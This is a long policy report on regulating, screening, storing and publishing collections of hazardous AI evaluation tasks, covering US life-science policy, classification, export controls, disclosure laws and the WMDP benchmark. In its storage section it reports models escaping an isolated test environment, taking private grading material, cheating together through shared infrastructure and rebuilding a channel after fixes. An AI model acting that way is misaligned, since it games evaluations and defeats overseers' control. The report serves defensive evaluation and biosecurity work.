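| US policy on high-risk life-science research (2026) | Institutions with federal life-science funding | Rarely, because it depends on experiments |
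| Classification by compilation | Information the US government owns or controls | Yes, by design |
| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons, whoever produces it | Possibly, but no higher court has decided |
| Export controls | Unpublished technology that goes to a foreign country or person | Only through its contents, mostly the answers |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Nobody yet | Only through laboratory data in the answer keys |
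| Disclosure laws in California and the EU | Developers of the most capable models | Only through results and samples |

### Dual-use research policy before 2026

Research policy comes first because whether it applies depends on the funding, which the holder knows before anyone writes a task. From 2012 the main US category was *dual-use research of concern* (DURC). It meant life-science research that experts could reasonably expect to provide "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security on a large scale.

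The definition includes knowledge and information, so it seems broad enough to cover a file of test tasks. Before applying it, though, reviewers asked whether a project involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins, and then whether it might produce one of seven effects, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to transmit. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, told its grant holders that the 2014 version covered any such project at an institution with federal life-science support, whoever paid for the project. A set of questions about a listed agent does nothing to the agent, so a reviewer would normally have set the questions aside before considering what a reader might learn from them.

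The policy came out of a dispute over two papers. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the public debate about such research to two NIH-funded projects on H5N1 bird flu in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

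The plan soon proved hard to carry out because officials had no workable system for giving the missing details to the scientists and health agencies that needed them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In late March, after reading revised manuscripts, the board voted for full publication of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The government issued the first DURC policy in the same week, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

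Press reports at the time said that each mutation in the Dutch virus had already appeared separately in nature. If so, much of what the paper added was the combination and the evidence that it worked. A reviewer who looked up the mutations one by one would have missed this. The board could judge the combination because it had a finished paper of a few pages, but nobody can read 5,000 tasks that way.

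In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, or OSTP, merged the DURC policies with a separate framework for potential pandemic pathogens. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that the new policy "vastly expands" the agents, toxins and types of experiment that need review. The policy still did not require review of purely computational work. It only encouraged institutions to oversee work that might lead to computer models capable of directly enabling the design of a dangerous agent, a description that fits a biological design tool better than a list of questions.

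The 2024 policy was hardly applied in practice. It took effect on 6 May 2025, a day after President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for it to be revised or replaced. On 7 May, NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's rules for carrying out the policy.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It drops the DURC category and the lists of agents in favour of a "risk-based approach". Its main target is *dangerous gain-of-function* research, meaning work on a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. The outcomes resemble the old list of effects. The policy bans federal funding for such research, and projects that might meet the definition go to a new independent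 review body. It also bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern outside the United States.

An institution that receives any federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research against these definitions, including projects that a private company pays for. An AI company without such funding has no duty under the policy, which only "strongly encouraged" unfunded institutions to adopt similar oversight. That may change. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes a clause under which officials will explore measures for privately funded research.

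Two sentences of the policy deal with computational work. The first applies the policy to proposals that include plans to create or modify an agent that is "the result of in silico research" (research done on a computer), if that work would or might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the second, research that stays on the computer, including developing software and designing new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of ...".

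A holder who only writes tasks, runs them and scores the replies is therefore almost certainly doing permitted work. This changes if someone proposes to check the answers in a laboratory, because an experiment that modified an agent could fall under the first sentence. It could also change if a partner in a country of concern worked on a federally funded collection. The policy defines life-science research to include bioinformatics and "all disciplines, methodologies, and applications of biology", and it is unclear whether that covers writing biology questions for an AI model.

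Another clause, under which research institutions "will avoid public release of information compromising national security", seems closer to the problem of a dangerous file. Its wording is not limited to experiments, and a collection could compromise security through its arrangement as well as through any one item. But the clause appears in a paragraph about overseeing gain-of-function research, and the policy gives no test or procedure for deciding when information is compromising. A cautious university would still want its lawyers to read the clause before posting a large set of hazardous tasks.

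The policy's definition of significant negative societal consequences also uses Bostrom's term, covering harmful effects that "could include an information hazard". Reviewers can therefore count what an experiment would teach people among its harms. The policy still doesn't cover a file of tasks, because its definition of dangerous research requires work with a biological agent.

Under the policy, OSTP will convene officials from several agencies "to monitor advancements at the intersection of biological sciences and artificial intelligence". The policy sets no rule for AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as an oversight body that will review how people use and develop AI in biology, but the policy gives it no power to approve or stop anything and sets no date for its first meeting or report.

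Many details depend on guidance from the funding agencies. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the independent review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. Another passage, however, allows departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027. Institutions also have until January to form their own review committees.

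On 16 November the guidance still seemed to be missing. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes updated to that date, said the projects NIH had flagged were paused until the agency set its own requirements. An institution with a borderline computational project should look for newer guidance before relying on the policy's general wording and, if there is none, ask its funder in writing. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who want tighter regulation feared the vague wording would make the rules less clear.

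### Whether to extend the policy to task collections

The policy's tests concern what a project might do to an organism, so a file of questions produces none of the seven outcomes, however much it might teach an attacker. The policy also requires investigators to declare before funding whether their proposal is risky, but a collection's hazard may appear only after a model has written several thousand tasks, software has grouped them and another model has attempted them. Investigators must keep evaluating their work after the declaration, but against the same definitions. Because the policy covers only the life sciences, it doesn't apply to tasks about cyberattacks.

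The best argument for extending the policy to such collections is consistency. Reviewers may already count an information hazard against an experiment, so it is odd to ignore a file whose only hazard is information. The extra work might also be small, because every institution with federal life-science funding has to set up a committee with at least five life-science experts, who could read a summary and a sample of the tasks. OSTP must review the policy at least every four years and consider risks from new technology, and it could make this change then.

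But five biologists may be poor judges of what a model can do with a question, or of what a novice can do with the model. They would also be five more people with access to the file. The independent body should take up to 90 days to review each case, about as long as the lag Raschka measured for the best open-weight model. If an open-weight model could soon write the same task text, the review might end just as secrecy stopped being useful. A broad rule could also cover a lot of ordinary bioinformatics. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the official summary from the health department's preparedness office, states that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research or its publication.

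There is also a case for controlling orders for synthetic DNA instead of the collection itself. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening these orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, it places duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on people who develop AI models or biological design tools. By 13 July 2027, recipients of federal funds must buy their synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the policy. Someone who used a task collection to learn what to order would still have to get the order past a supplier. That protection works whether the knowledge came from the collection, a textbook or a chatbot, but it doesn't prevent harms that need no synthetic DNA.

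Extending the rules broadly would probably burden many harmless projects and still miss AI companies, which don't need federal life-science money. A narrower duty is easier to defend, such as requiring a federally funded team to notify its committee when a collection on dangerous biology acquires expert-checked answers or result labels for an unreleased model. Those are the parts an attacker would find hardest to rebuild.

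### Classification by compilation

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, is the only US rule that explicitly addresses aggregation hazard. It sets out how officials may classify information as secret. Section 1.7(e) lets them classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

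Suppose a government laboratory gives an unreleased model 2,000 unclassified tasks, and the results show that it can help with seven of the nine stages of a weapons project. No single task reveals that pattern. If an authorised official could reasonably expect disclosing the pattern to damage national security, and could identify or describe the damage, the official could classify the results and leave the tasks unclassified. But if one task already revealed the pattern, the compilation would fail the second test, and the official would have to consider classifying that task instead.

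Neither test depends on the number of items, so a collection of 5,000 tasks doesn't qualify just because it is long. The wording is much closer to Denning's *data association*, in which the secret is a link between pieces of data, than to the Army systems that made any set of more than five records secret. Defense Department rules also require a written explanation on any material classified in this way, so somebody has to state the relationship that the compilation reveals.

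The rule covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. If a contractor builds a collection for a federal agency, the government can therefore classify the whole file, including parts the contractor took from public sources. The order does not cover an identical collection that a company builds for its own use.

Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts data on their design and manufacture from the moment the data exist, no matter who produces the data, unless the government has declassified them. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the act to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from public sources, interviews and visits to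 nuclear facilities.

The government's lawyers argued that it could censor information from the public domain if the information became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster, though he did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement.

In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, who had independently put together much of the same information. The government therefore dropped its case before an appeal court could rule, ending an injunction that had lasted about six months, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The government's theory remains untested in the higher courts, so a private holder of machine-written nuclear tasks can't safely assume that a collection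 falls outside the act because its sources are public. It is sensible to ask the Department of Energy before generating any such tasks, since the restricted data may already exist by the time a lawyer reads the finished file.

Claims that a collection is dangerous are hard to refute and so easy to abuse. The legal scholar David Pozen made this criticism in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), which studied how US agencies had used the mosaic effect to withhold documents. An agency doesn't have to show that anyone has put the pieces together, only that a clever adversary might. A judge doesn't know what the adversary already has, so can't show that the agency is wrong. An agency could use that reasoning to keep almost any harmless document secret. Pozen accepted that real mosaics exist, and wanted judges to press agencies for a specific and plausible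 account of the harm.

Two federal appeal courts disagreed about the theory in 2002. After the attacks of September 2001, the government had closed certain deportation hearings to the public, arguing that terrorists could piece together harmless details from them. One court rejected the argument in August, partly because the government could use it to close almost anything, and the other accepted it in October. The government made the same claims in both cases, and the outcome depended mainly on how far the judges trusted its forecast.

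Pozen's objection applies equally to a company that refuses to share its tasks with outside evaluators because, it says, the set is more dangerous than the individual tasks. The company may be right, but an outsider can't check unless it names the relationship between tasks that it fears and lets at least one independent person see the evidence.

### Export controls

The July policy does not change export controls. The Commerce Department runs the main US export regulations for goods with civilian uses, and the State Department runs those for military items. Both sets cover technical information as well as objects. Showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a holder with international staff may be exporting without sending anything abroad.

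Neither set has a rule about aggregation. Whether a file is controlled usually depends on whether it contains information needed to develop, produce or use an item on a control list. Task text seldom contains such information, but worked answers might, and a few hundred answers about the same process could amount to controlled know-how even if no single answer did. For cyberattack tasks, the Commerce Department controls some technology for developing intrusion software, with exceptions for people who report vulnerabilities or respond to incidents.

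The Commerce rules exempt published unclassified information, meaning information the public can get and pass on without restriction. Posting a file on an open website is normally enough. This gives holders an odd incentive to publish, because one who puts the whole collection online is usually outside the Commerce rules, while one who sends an encrypted copy to three trusted evaluators in another country may need a licence. The WMDP questions went through an export compliance review before release, and the holder of a restricted collection has at least as much reason to seek one.

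Publishing information does not always exempt it from export controls. State Department officials have taken the view that a person may need permission under the department's rules *before* making technical data public. In 2013 they told a Texas company, Defense Distributed, to take down its files for printing guns, which led to years of lawsuits. The Commerce Department took over most such files in 2020. Its rules exempt published information, with an exception for files that are ready for a machine to make a firearm, which stay controlled even when they are on the open internet. The exception doesn't cover test tasks, but it is a precedent for treating information more strictly once a machine can act on it directly, as a computer can with the working exploit in a cyberattack task's answer key.

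A federal criminal statute forbids distributing information that is wholly or partly about making or using a weapon of mass destruction if the distributor intends it to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. The statute doesn't cover an evaluator who publishes in good faith.

European rules have exemptions for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain, and the H5N1 dispute tested both. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He obtained it under protest, and his employer went to court. In 2013 a district court sided with the government. It reasoned that although the team used published methods, it had also taken steps of its own, so the result was not in the public domain. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question. The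 district court's reasoning is therefore not binding, but it is still a concern for a European holder whose tasks combine public facts in a new way.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

In early 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins and other institutions proposed in *Science* that governments control certain data directly by sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay at the lowest level, without restrictions. The highest levels would hold measurements that could teach an AI model how changes to a pathogen affect dangerous properties such as transmissibility. Access rules would tighten with each level, and researchers would have to use the most sensitive data inside a secure computing environment.

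The proposal is based on the view that data are harder to reproduce than software, which is consistent with what *ReproBAIT* found when coding agents rebuilt biological tools from short descriptions. It would probably not cover ordinary questions and headings, including groupings that reveal the order of steps. It might cover an answer key like the one for *DRYLAB-Bench*, which consists of laboratory measurements. But those measurements came from existing databases, and the proposal is aimed mainly at new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public.

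The levels are not currently binding on anyone. Some in Congress are instead interested in making biological data easier for models to use. The Congressional Research Service describes a Senate bill that would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards to ensure that certain biological datasets are "ready for use" in AI models. A holder can still use the scheme to label answer keys, which would make it easier to comply if a funder or journal adopted a similar one.

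### Duties to publish results

The remaining rules instead require developers to disclose what their tests found. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had passed no law giving any agency broad authority over AI by mid-November, so much of the regulation comes from state law.

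The act doesn't require anyone to publish test tasks, and it allows a developer to remove material from its reports where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the full version for five years. A company can therefore report that a model stayed below a danger threshold while leaving out the table of stages the model solved. The description of a redaction needs some care, because a reader who sees that the company removed the results for stage four knows which stage to think about.

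The act's definition of catastrophic risk could easily overlook aggregation. It excludes risks from information that a model provides if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from another source. The risk from a complete plan that a model had assembled from forty scattered papers would be excluded if each sentence were judged separately, but not if the plan were judged as a whole, because no public source contains the plan in a similar form. The act doesn't make clear which reading is right, and a developer that tests its model with separate questions will tend to adopt the first.

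In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document their adversarial testing. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out these duties in more detail, and companies that sign it send a full report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They publish a summary only if, and only to the extent that, the public needs it to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

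The full report matters most to the holder of a collection. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. Five tasks reveal little about a set of 5,000, and the AI Act binds officials to confidentiality. But if ten companies each report on 30 evaluations, the AI Office will hold 1,500 tasks with replies from ten rival models, a collection that no single developer has. Each developer can mark its own samples as sensitive, but only the AI Office can review the whole set.

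## Limiting, screening and storing the tasks

None of these rules limits how many dangerous tasks a team may generate, and the team itself makes most decisions about checking and storing them. It has the most freedom in those decisions before anyone outside has a copy. Tasks that are never generated can't leak, so the easiest precautions are those taken before the generator runs.

### Deciding what to generate

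A team should start from a stated threat, because if it only asks a generator for "dangerous chemistry tasks", it can't tell which tasks matter or when it has enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on testing practice in AI companies, describes how developers and outside experts write scenarios of how a harm might occur, then test for *bottlenecks*, the abilities attackers lack. CSIS also recommends that evaluators name the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources the actor already has. As a harmless example, suppose a home cook has an ordinary oven and one week to make a five-tier wedding cake. If experts agree that stacking the tiers is the hard part, the generator can write tasks about supports and transport and leave out sponge recipes, which the cook can easily find.

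The experts may be wrong about the bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that can't generate ideas for new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested, and that two models with different strengths may together overcome an obstacle that neither could alone. Threats also change, so *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) calls for regular updates. One hedge is to devote a tenth of the tasks to topics outside the stated threat and delete those tasks if they reveal nothing.

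A team can base its cap on the number of tasks on the precision it needs. If the tasks are a random sample of what the generator might write about a bottleneck, 100 of them are enough to measure the subject's success rate to within about ten percentage points, 400 to within five, and 10,000 to within one. Few decisions about releasing a model depend on whether it solves 62% of the tasks or 66%. Going from 400 tasks to 10,000 therefore helps the evaluator little, but gives anyone who steals the file 25 times as much training data.

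The cap is most limiting when a dangerous ability is rare. If an ability shows in only one in every 500 possible tasks, a random 400 tasks have a 45% chance of missing it, and 1,500 tasks have a 5% chance. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may run part of a large benchmark first and expand to the rest if the results come close to an area of concern. A team can generate tasks in the same way, writing more only where the subject did well, though this won't help find an ability if the first 400 tasks showed no sign of it.

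The team also needs a rule for stopping. Lu and colleagues' system was still producing novel tasks after 5,000 rounds, so waiting for novelty to run out could take a very long time. It makes more sense to stop when new tasks no longer change the assessment. Before starting, the team writes down the questions the tasks are meant to answer, such as whether the subject can get a novice past each bottleneck. It then generates tasks in batches of 50 and stops when three batches in a row change none of the answers. Even after those 150 tasks, up to 2% of further tasks might still change an answer (at 95% confidence), or 200 in the next 10,000. The generator may also have started repeating itself, so the last batch should come from a different model.

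The remaining option is to ask about a related, less dangerous topic, known as a *proxy*, but a model's score on the proxy may not track the ability that matters. The best-documented attempt to manage this trade-off is a benchmark that people wrote by hand.

### How experts made the WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public test of hazardous knowledge designed not to help attackers. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and consultants wrote four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cost over $200,000 in total, or at least $48 each, compared with $0.34 for each of Lu and colleagues' machine-written tasks. The benchmark also tests *unlearning*, which means removing knowledge from a model after training.

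The team began with threat models. For biology they used a chain that runs from the idea for an attack through a loop of designing, building, testing and learning to the release of the agent. A cyberattack had four stages, and a chemical attack ran from buying materials to using the weapon. They then looked for questions between general knowledge, which a model should keep, and directly dangerous knowledge, which they didn't want to print. They found these proxies in three ways:

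- A *precursor* comes earlier on the path to the hazard. Published research on enhancing pathogens is a precursor to developing new viruses.
- A *neighbour* belongs to the same topic as the hazard but is less sensitive. Questions about obtaining or making chemicals vary widely in danger, so the team collected questions near the boundary of the sensitive ones.
- A *component* is one part of the hazard. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and the team wrote questions about such parts separately.

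The component method can still leave an aggregation hazard, because the parts one question leaves out may be elsewhere in the same file.

At least two experts from different organisations then checked every question for quality. Subject experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, based on their own view of the risks, and the team excluded flagged questions immediately. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged the sensitivity of every question in those fields. Cybersecurity questions did not get this extra check. Finally, with help from outside lawyers, the team assessed whether publication would comply with US export controls.

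Li and colleagues removed 122 of their 1,642 biology questions, about 7%, as sensitive. They kept these as a private set to test whether the public questions were a good proxy. Two open-weight models scored similarly on the private and public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. On the public ones, unlearning cut the smaller model's score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The team takes the similar scores as a sign that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for more hazardous knowledge.

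The scores from before unlearning are the better evidence, because the unlearning method would probably have lowered the score on almost any questions about viruses. It cut the smaller model's score on a general virology test from 52.4% to 22.9%. The same people also wrote both sets of questions in the same format. The result supports using proxies for factual knowledge, but the paper acknowledges that multiple-choice questions may miss dangers that appear only when a model carries out a whole project.

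### Which count to use

WMDP has two published sizes, and a reader who mixes them up will get the wrong totals for each field.

| Version | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release, March 2024 | 1,520 | 2,225 | 412 | 4,157 |
| Current version, since April 2024 | 1,273 | 1,987 | 408 | 3,668 |

The current version has 3,668 questions, according to the conference paper by Li and colleagues. Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* page offers about 3,670 for download, and recent work such as *ICCU* (2026) uses the same version. The larger total appears in older documents, including *The WMDP Benchmark*, a summary by the Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the test. The larger version is still useful for reading the published breakdown by attack stage, which refers to it.

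According to the project's notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the team removed some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. The team did not give danger as a reason for shrinking the set. Removing the less hazardous biology questions probably made the average biology question a little more hazardous in the smaller version.

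### Whether anyone checked WMDP as a whole

In the expert sensitivity checks that Li and colleagues report, reviewers assessed questions individually. A few decisions concerned the whole set. The team consulted outside biosecurity experts on which areas of biology to include, and held back extra material on releasing pandemic agents. Lawyers reviewed the benchmark's publication, but Li and colleagues do not say whether that review considered combinations of questions. They also do not report that anyone read the finished set to see what the questions revealed together.

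In a list of possible side effects, the paper concedes that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", and it offers the screening process as the remedy. But screening questions one at a time doesn't address how they fit together. In the published breakdown, 1,455 of the original 2,225 cybersecurity questions concern finding flaws and preparing attacks, which the team considered often the hardest stage.

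This doesn't make WMDP dangerous. Its questions avoid the worst material, many came from open-access papers, and people familiar with cyberattacks already know which stage is hard. The same approach would be riskier for thousands of tasks from an unrestricted generator, in a field where experts have not published an account of the difficulties.

### Reading 10,000 tasks one by one

Suppose a collection has 10,000 tasks, of which 50 are hazardous even on their own. Two reviewers read every task, each catches 80% of the hazardous ones, and the team removes any task that either one flags. If their mistakes are independent, each hazardous task has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of getting past both, so about two of the 50 remain. At three minutes per task, the work takes 1,000 expert hours, or about three months of full-time reading for each reviewer. Experts removed 7% of WMDP's biology questions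 as hazardous. If the same share of this collection were hazardous, about 30 hazardous tasks would remain after review.

Reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder to recognise as dangerous than others. Suppose 40 of the 50 hazardous tasks are obvious, and each reviewer catches 95% of them. The other ten use plain language or depend on a recent discovery, and each reviewer catches only 20% of them. Each reviewer still catches 80% overall, but two reviewers together miss six or seven tasks, nearly all from the difficult ten, instead of the two they would miss if their mistakes were independent. A third reviewer with the same catch rates would reduce the number missed to about five, compared with fewer than one if the mistakes were independent.

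The reviewers' results can hide this problem. A common way to estimate how many errors remain is to measure how much two reviewers agree. If each flags 40 hazardous tasks and 32 are the same, each seems to catch 80% of what exists, which implies a total of 50. If the reviewers shared blind spots, they would agree on 36 or 37 instead. The same calculation would then give a total of about 44, and the team would conclude that it had found nearly all of them.

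Reviewers with different backgrounds are less likely to share blind spots. WMDP drew its quality checkers from different organisations, which helps, but two virologists may have read the same papers even if they work in different places. A better pair might be a virologist and someone who has studied how real plots failed. The team can also add a few previously rejected tasks to the review set and count how many each reviewer catches, using ones that are hard to spot because obvious ones would overstate the reviewers' accuracy.

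Screening also removes harmless tasks, which can cause the evaluation to miss capabilities. If each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the harmless tasks, the team discards about 394 of them along with the 48 hazardous ones. Those 394 are likely to be close to the dangerous topics, where the evaluator most needs to test. A third expert could recheck all the flagged tasks in about 22 hours and restore the harmless ones.

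A model can shorten the reading by screening the tasks first. If it passes 2,000 suspicious tasks to the two human reviewers, including 48 of the 50 hazardous ones, they need 200 hours. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, about four hazardous tasks remain. This result depends on the model's catch rate, and a model related to the generator may miss the same hazards the generator did.

Screening also creates a second, more dangerous collection. The rejected tasks form a short list of what the experts feared most. WMDP's 122 private questions are an example. The team should delete the rejected tasks or guard them more closely than the tasks it keeps.

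### Reviewing the set as a whole

In set review, reviewers look for dangers that item review misses, and they must do this without reading every combination of tasks. The procedure below starts from the stated threat.

1. Hide the existing headings and have a model assign each task to a stage of the attack. People then check a random sample of 385 assignments, which takes about 19 hours.
2. For each route to the harm, mark the stages where at least one task would help an attacker. A route with every stage filled is a complete chain. Six stages with 20 tasks each make 64 million possible chains, but a reviewer who sorts the tasks by stage has only six piles to consider.
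3. Break each complete chain by withdrawing one stage from general use. Choose the stage that is hardest to learn about from public sources, and withdraw every task that conveys it, including near-duplicates.
4. Remove headings, stage numbers, ratings and dates from the remaining tasks. Replace their identifiers with random ones and shuffle the file. Then ask a capable model to restore the order.
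5. Give the file to a person who is new to the collection and has about the same skills as the attacker. A second newcomer gets the same time and the same model but no file. After two days, both write down what they think the main obstacles are and how an attacker would deal with them, without trying anything in practice.
6. Compare their answers with the conclusions the team least wants an attacker to reach. Repeat the review whenever a new batch arrives, since a few new tasks can complete a chain.

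The fourth step includes its own test, in which the model tries to put pairs of tasks in the right order. Random guessing would get half the pairs right. If the model gets 90% right, stripping the labels has achieved little, and the team has to rely on withdrawing a stage.

The newcomers need access to a model because an attacker would have it. Li and colleagues pointed out in their paper that a model with a high score might lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into a weapon. That is less reassuring now. CSIS cites a May 2026 finding that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models can finish alone has been doubling every few months.

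Comparing two newcomers, one with the task file and one without, can reveal a problem, though two people are too few to measure uplift. If the one with the file identifies an obstacle that the other missed, the team can check which tasks revealed it. If neither learns anything, a more talented reader still might. The team should choose people who already work under confidentiality rules, because if the test finds a problem, someone has learned something dangerous.

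The whole procedure might take 70 hours, compared with 1,000 for item review. Its main weakness is that nobody seems to have published a trial of anything like it on a dangerous collection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, has no title specifically about screening or storing test tasks.

Set review also conflicts with reviews that look for gaps in a test's coverage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside experts who do this because a test with a missing stage may overlook a danger. Set reviewers, however, are concerned about sets that contain every stage. A team can satisfy both kinds of reviewer by keeping the complete set but letting very few people open all of it.

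### Storing the collection

AI models can threaten a stored collection, as can thieves and careless staff. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and obtained private grading material. CSIS refers to a timeline in which the trouble began weeks earlier, when models in training received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and used shared infrastructure to cheat together. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt a way to communicate.

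The subject should therefore have no access to the answers. With tasks in Lu and colleagues' format, the team would first need to separate the instruction from the scoring function. The subject's machine should receive only the instruction, and the subject's replies should go to a scoring machine that the subject cannot access. The team should also remove broken tasks before the test. At the error rate in Lu and colleagues' sample, about 780 of 10,000 tasks would be unclear or invalid, and some of those might be impossible.

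The closest guidance on human access concerns outside testers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on workshops and interviews with 39 experts. It recommends giving each person the least access and data the job requires, for a limited time. These principles work just as well inside the team. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers already separate the people who assess models from the people who build them. This is meant to keep assessments objective, but it also makes test tasks less likely to end up in training data.

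*Divided custody* means that no single person can open the whole collection. The team could store the tasks, answers and result labels separately, each under its own random identifiers, and encrypt the table that links them. Three people would each hold part of the key, and any two parts would open the table. If each holder independently has a 2% chance of being hacked or bribed in a given year, an attacker has about a 0.12% chance of getting at least two parts, compared with 2% if one person held the whole key. As with reviewers, the benefit shrinks when failures have a common cause, such as one administrator controlling the laptops that store all three parts.

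*Access records* should show who opened which tasks, when and how many. They won't stop a patient insider who copies ten tasks a day, but they help a team work out what it has lost. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Teams should keep the records on a system that neither the subject nor ordinary users can change.

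Most colleagues need only a verdict for each bottleneck, not the result labels, and the people who decide on release can see more detail. The Frontier Model Forum puts private test datasets in its most restricted category, along with model vulnerabilities. It would allow wider sharing of the vulnerabilities once they are fixed or after a set period, such as 12 months, though a set period is less suitable for open-weight models.

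Deletion dates limit the time during which the collection could leak. If the chance of a leak is 2% each year, a file kept for ten years has about an 18% chance of leaking, and one kept for two years has about a 4% chance. The table gives suggestions for who needs each kind of material and when to delete it.

| Material | Who needs it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | People running the tests | When a better test replaces it |
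| Answers and scoring rules | The scoring machine and its maintainers | With the task text |
| Headings and the map of stages | Set reviewers | After each review |
| Difficulty and severity ratings | Reviewers | When screening ends |
| Result labels and summary report | People deciding on release | When the decision no longer depends on them, with a check every 12 months |
| Rejected tasks | Nobody, unless they form a private test | At once, or with that test |
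| Generator, prompts and settings | People writing tasks | When generation ends |

Deleting the tasks achieves little while the generator and its prompts remain. Copies may also survive in backups, on reviewers' laptops and in the logs of any company whose model wrote or scored the tasks. The team should find out how long that company keeps its logs before sending it anything sensitive.

Deleting everything would make it hard to compare a new model with an old one on the same test, or to investigate a result that later looks wrong. One compromise is to keep about 200 well-reviewed tasks for comparison, generate the rest for each test and delete them afterwards. The temporary tasks would get much less expert checking, so scores on them would be less reliable. Legal duties, such as California's requirement to keep unredacted safety reports for five years, may also override a deletion date.

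## Choosing what to publish, share or withhold

Someone outside the team will eventually ask for a copy of the collection, perhaps a researcher who wants to repeat the test or a regulator who doubts a published score. The holder can decide separately on each layer, for example by publishing the task text but not the result labels. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), a study of safeguards for AI research agents, releases its code, prompts and scoring tools, but restricts or withholds material such as templates for getting past a model's safeguards where the risk outweighs the benefit.

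### The options, from most to least open

| Option | What it stops | What science loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Nothing | Nothing at first, but the test loses value as models train on it |
| A sample | Most of the training data, and some coverage and linking | The means to repeat the full test |
| Questions with hashed answers | Direct reading of the answers | Open-ended tasks, and outside checks on the answer key |
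| Access on application | Anonymous attackers and automated crawlers | The work of people who are turned away or never apply |
| Testing run by the holder | Every mechanism, except through what the results reveal | Independent checks on the tasks and scoring |
| Scores only | Everything except a coarse form of result labels | The means to explain or challenge a score |
| No disclosure | Everything, unless the collection leaks | Everything, including the knowledge that somebody has done the work |

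A sample reveals more than its size suggests. If the tasks cover nine stages equally and the holder publishes 20 at random, readers will see about eight of the nine on average. Drawing all 20 from one early stage avoids this, but then outsiders cannot judge the quality of the other tasks.

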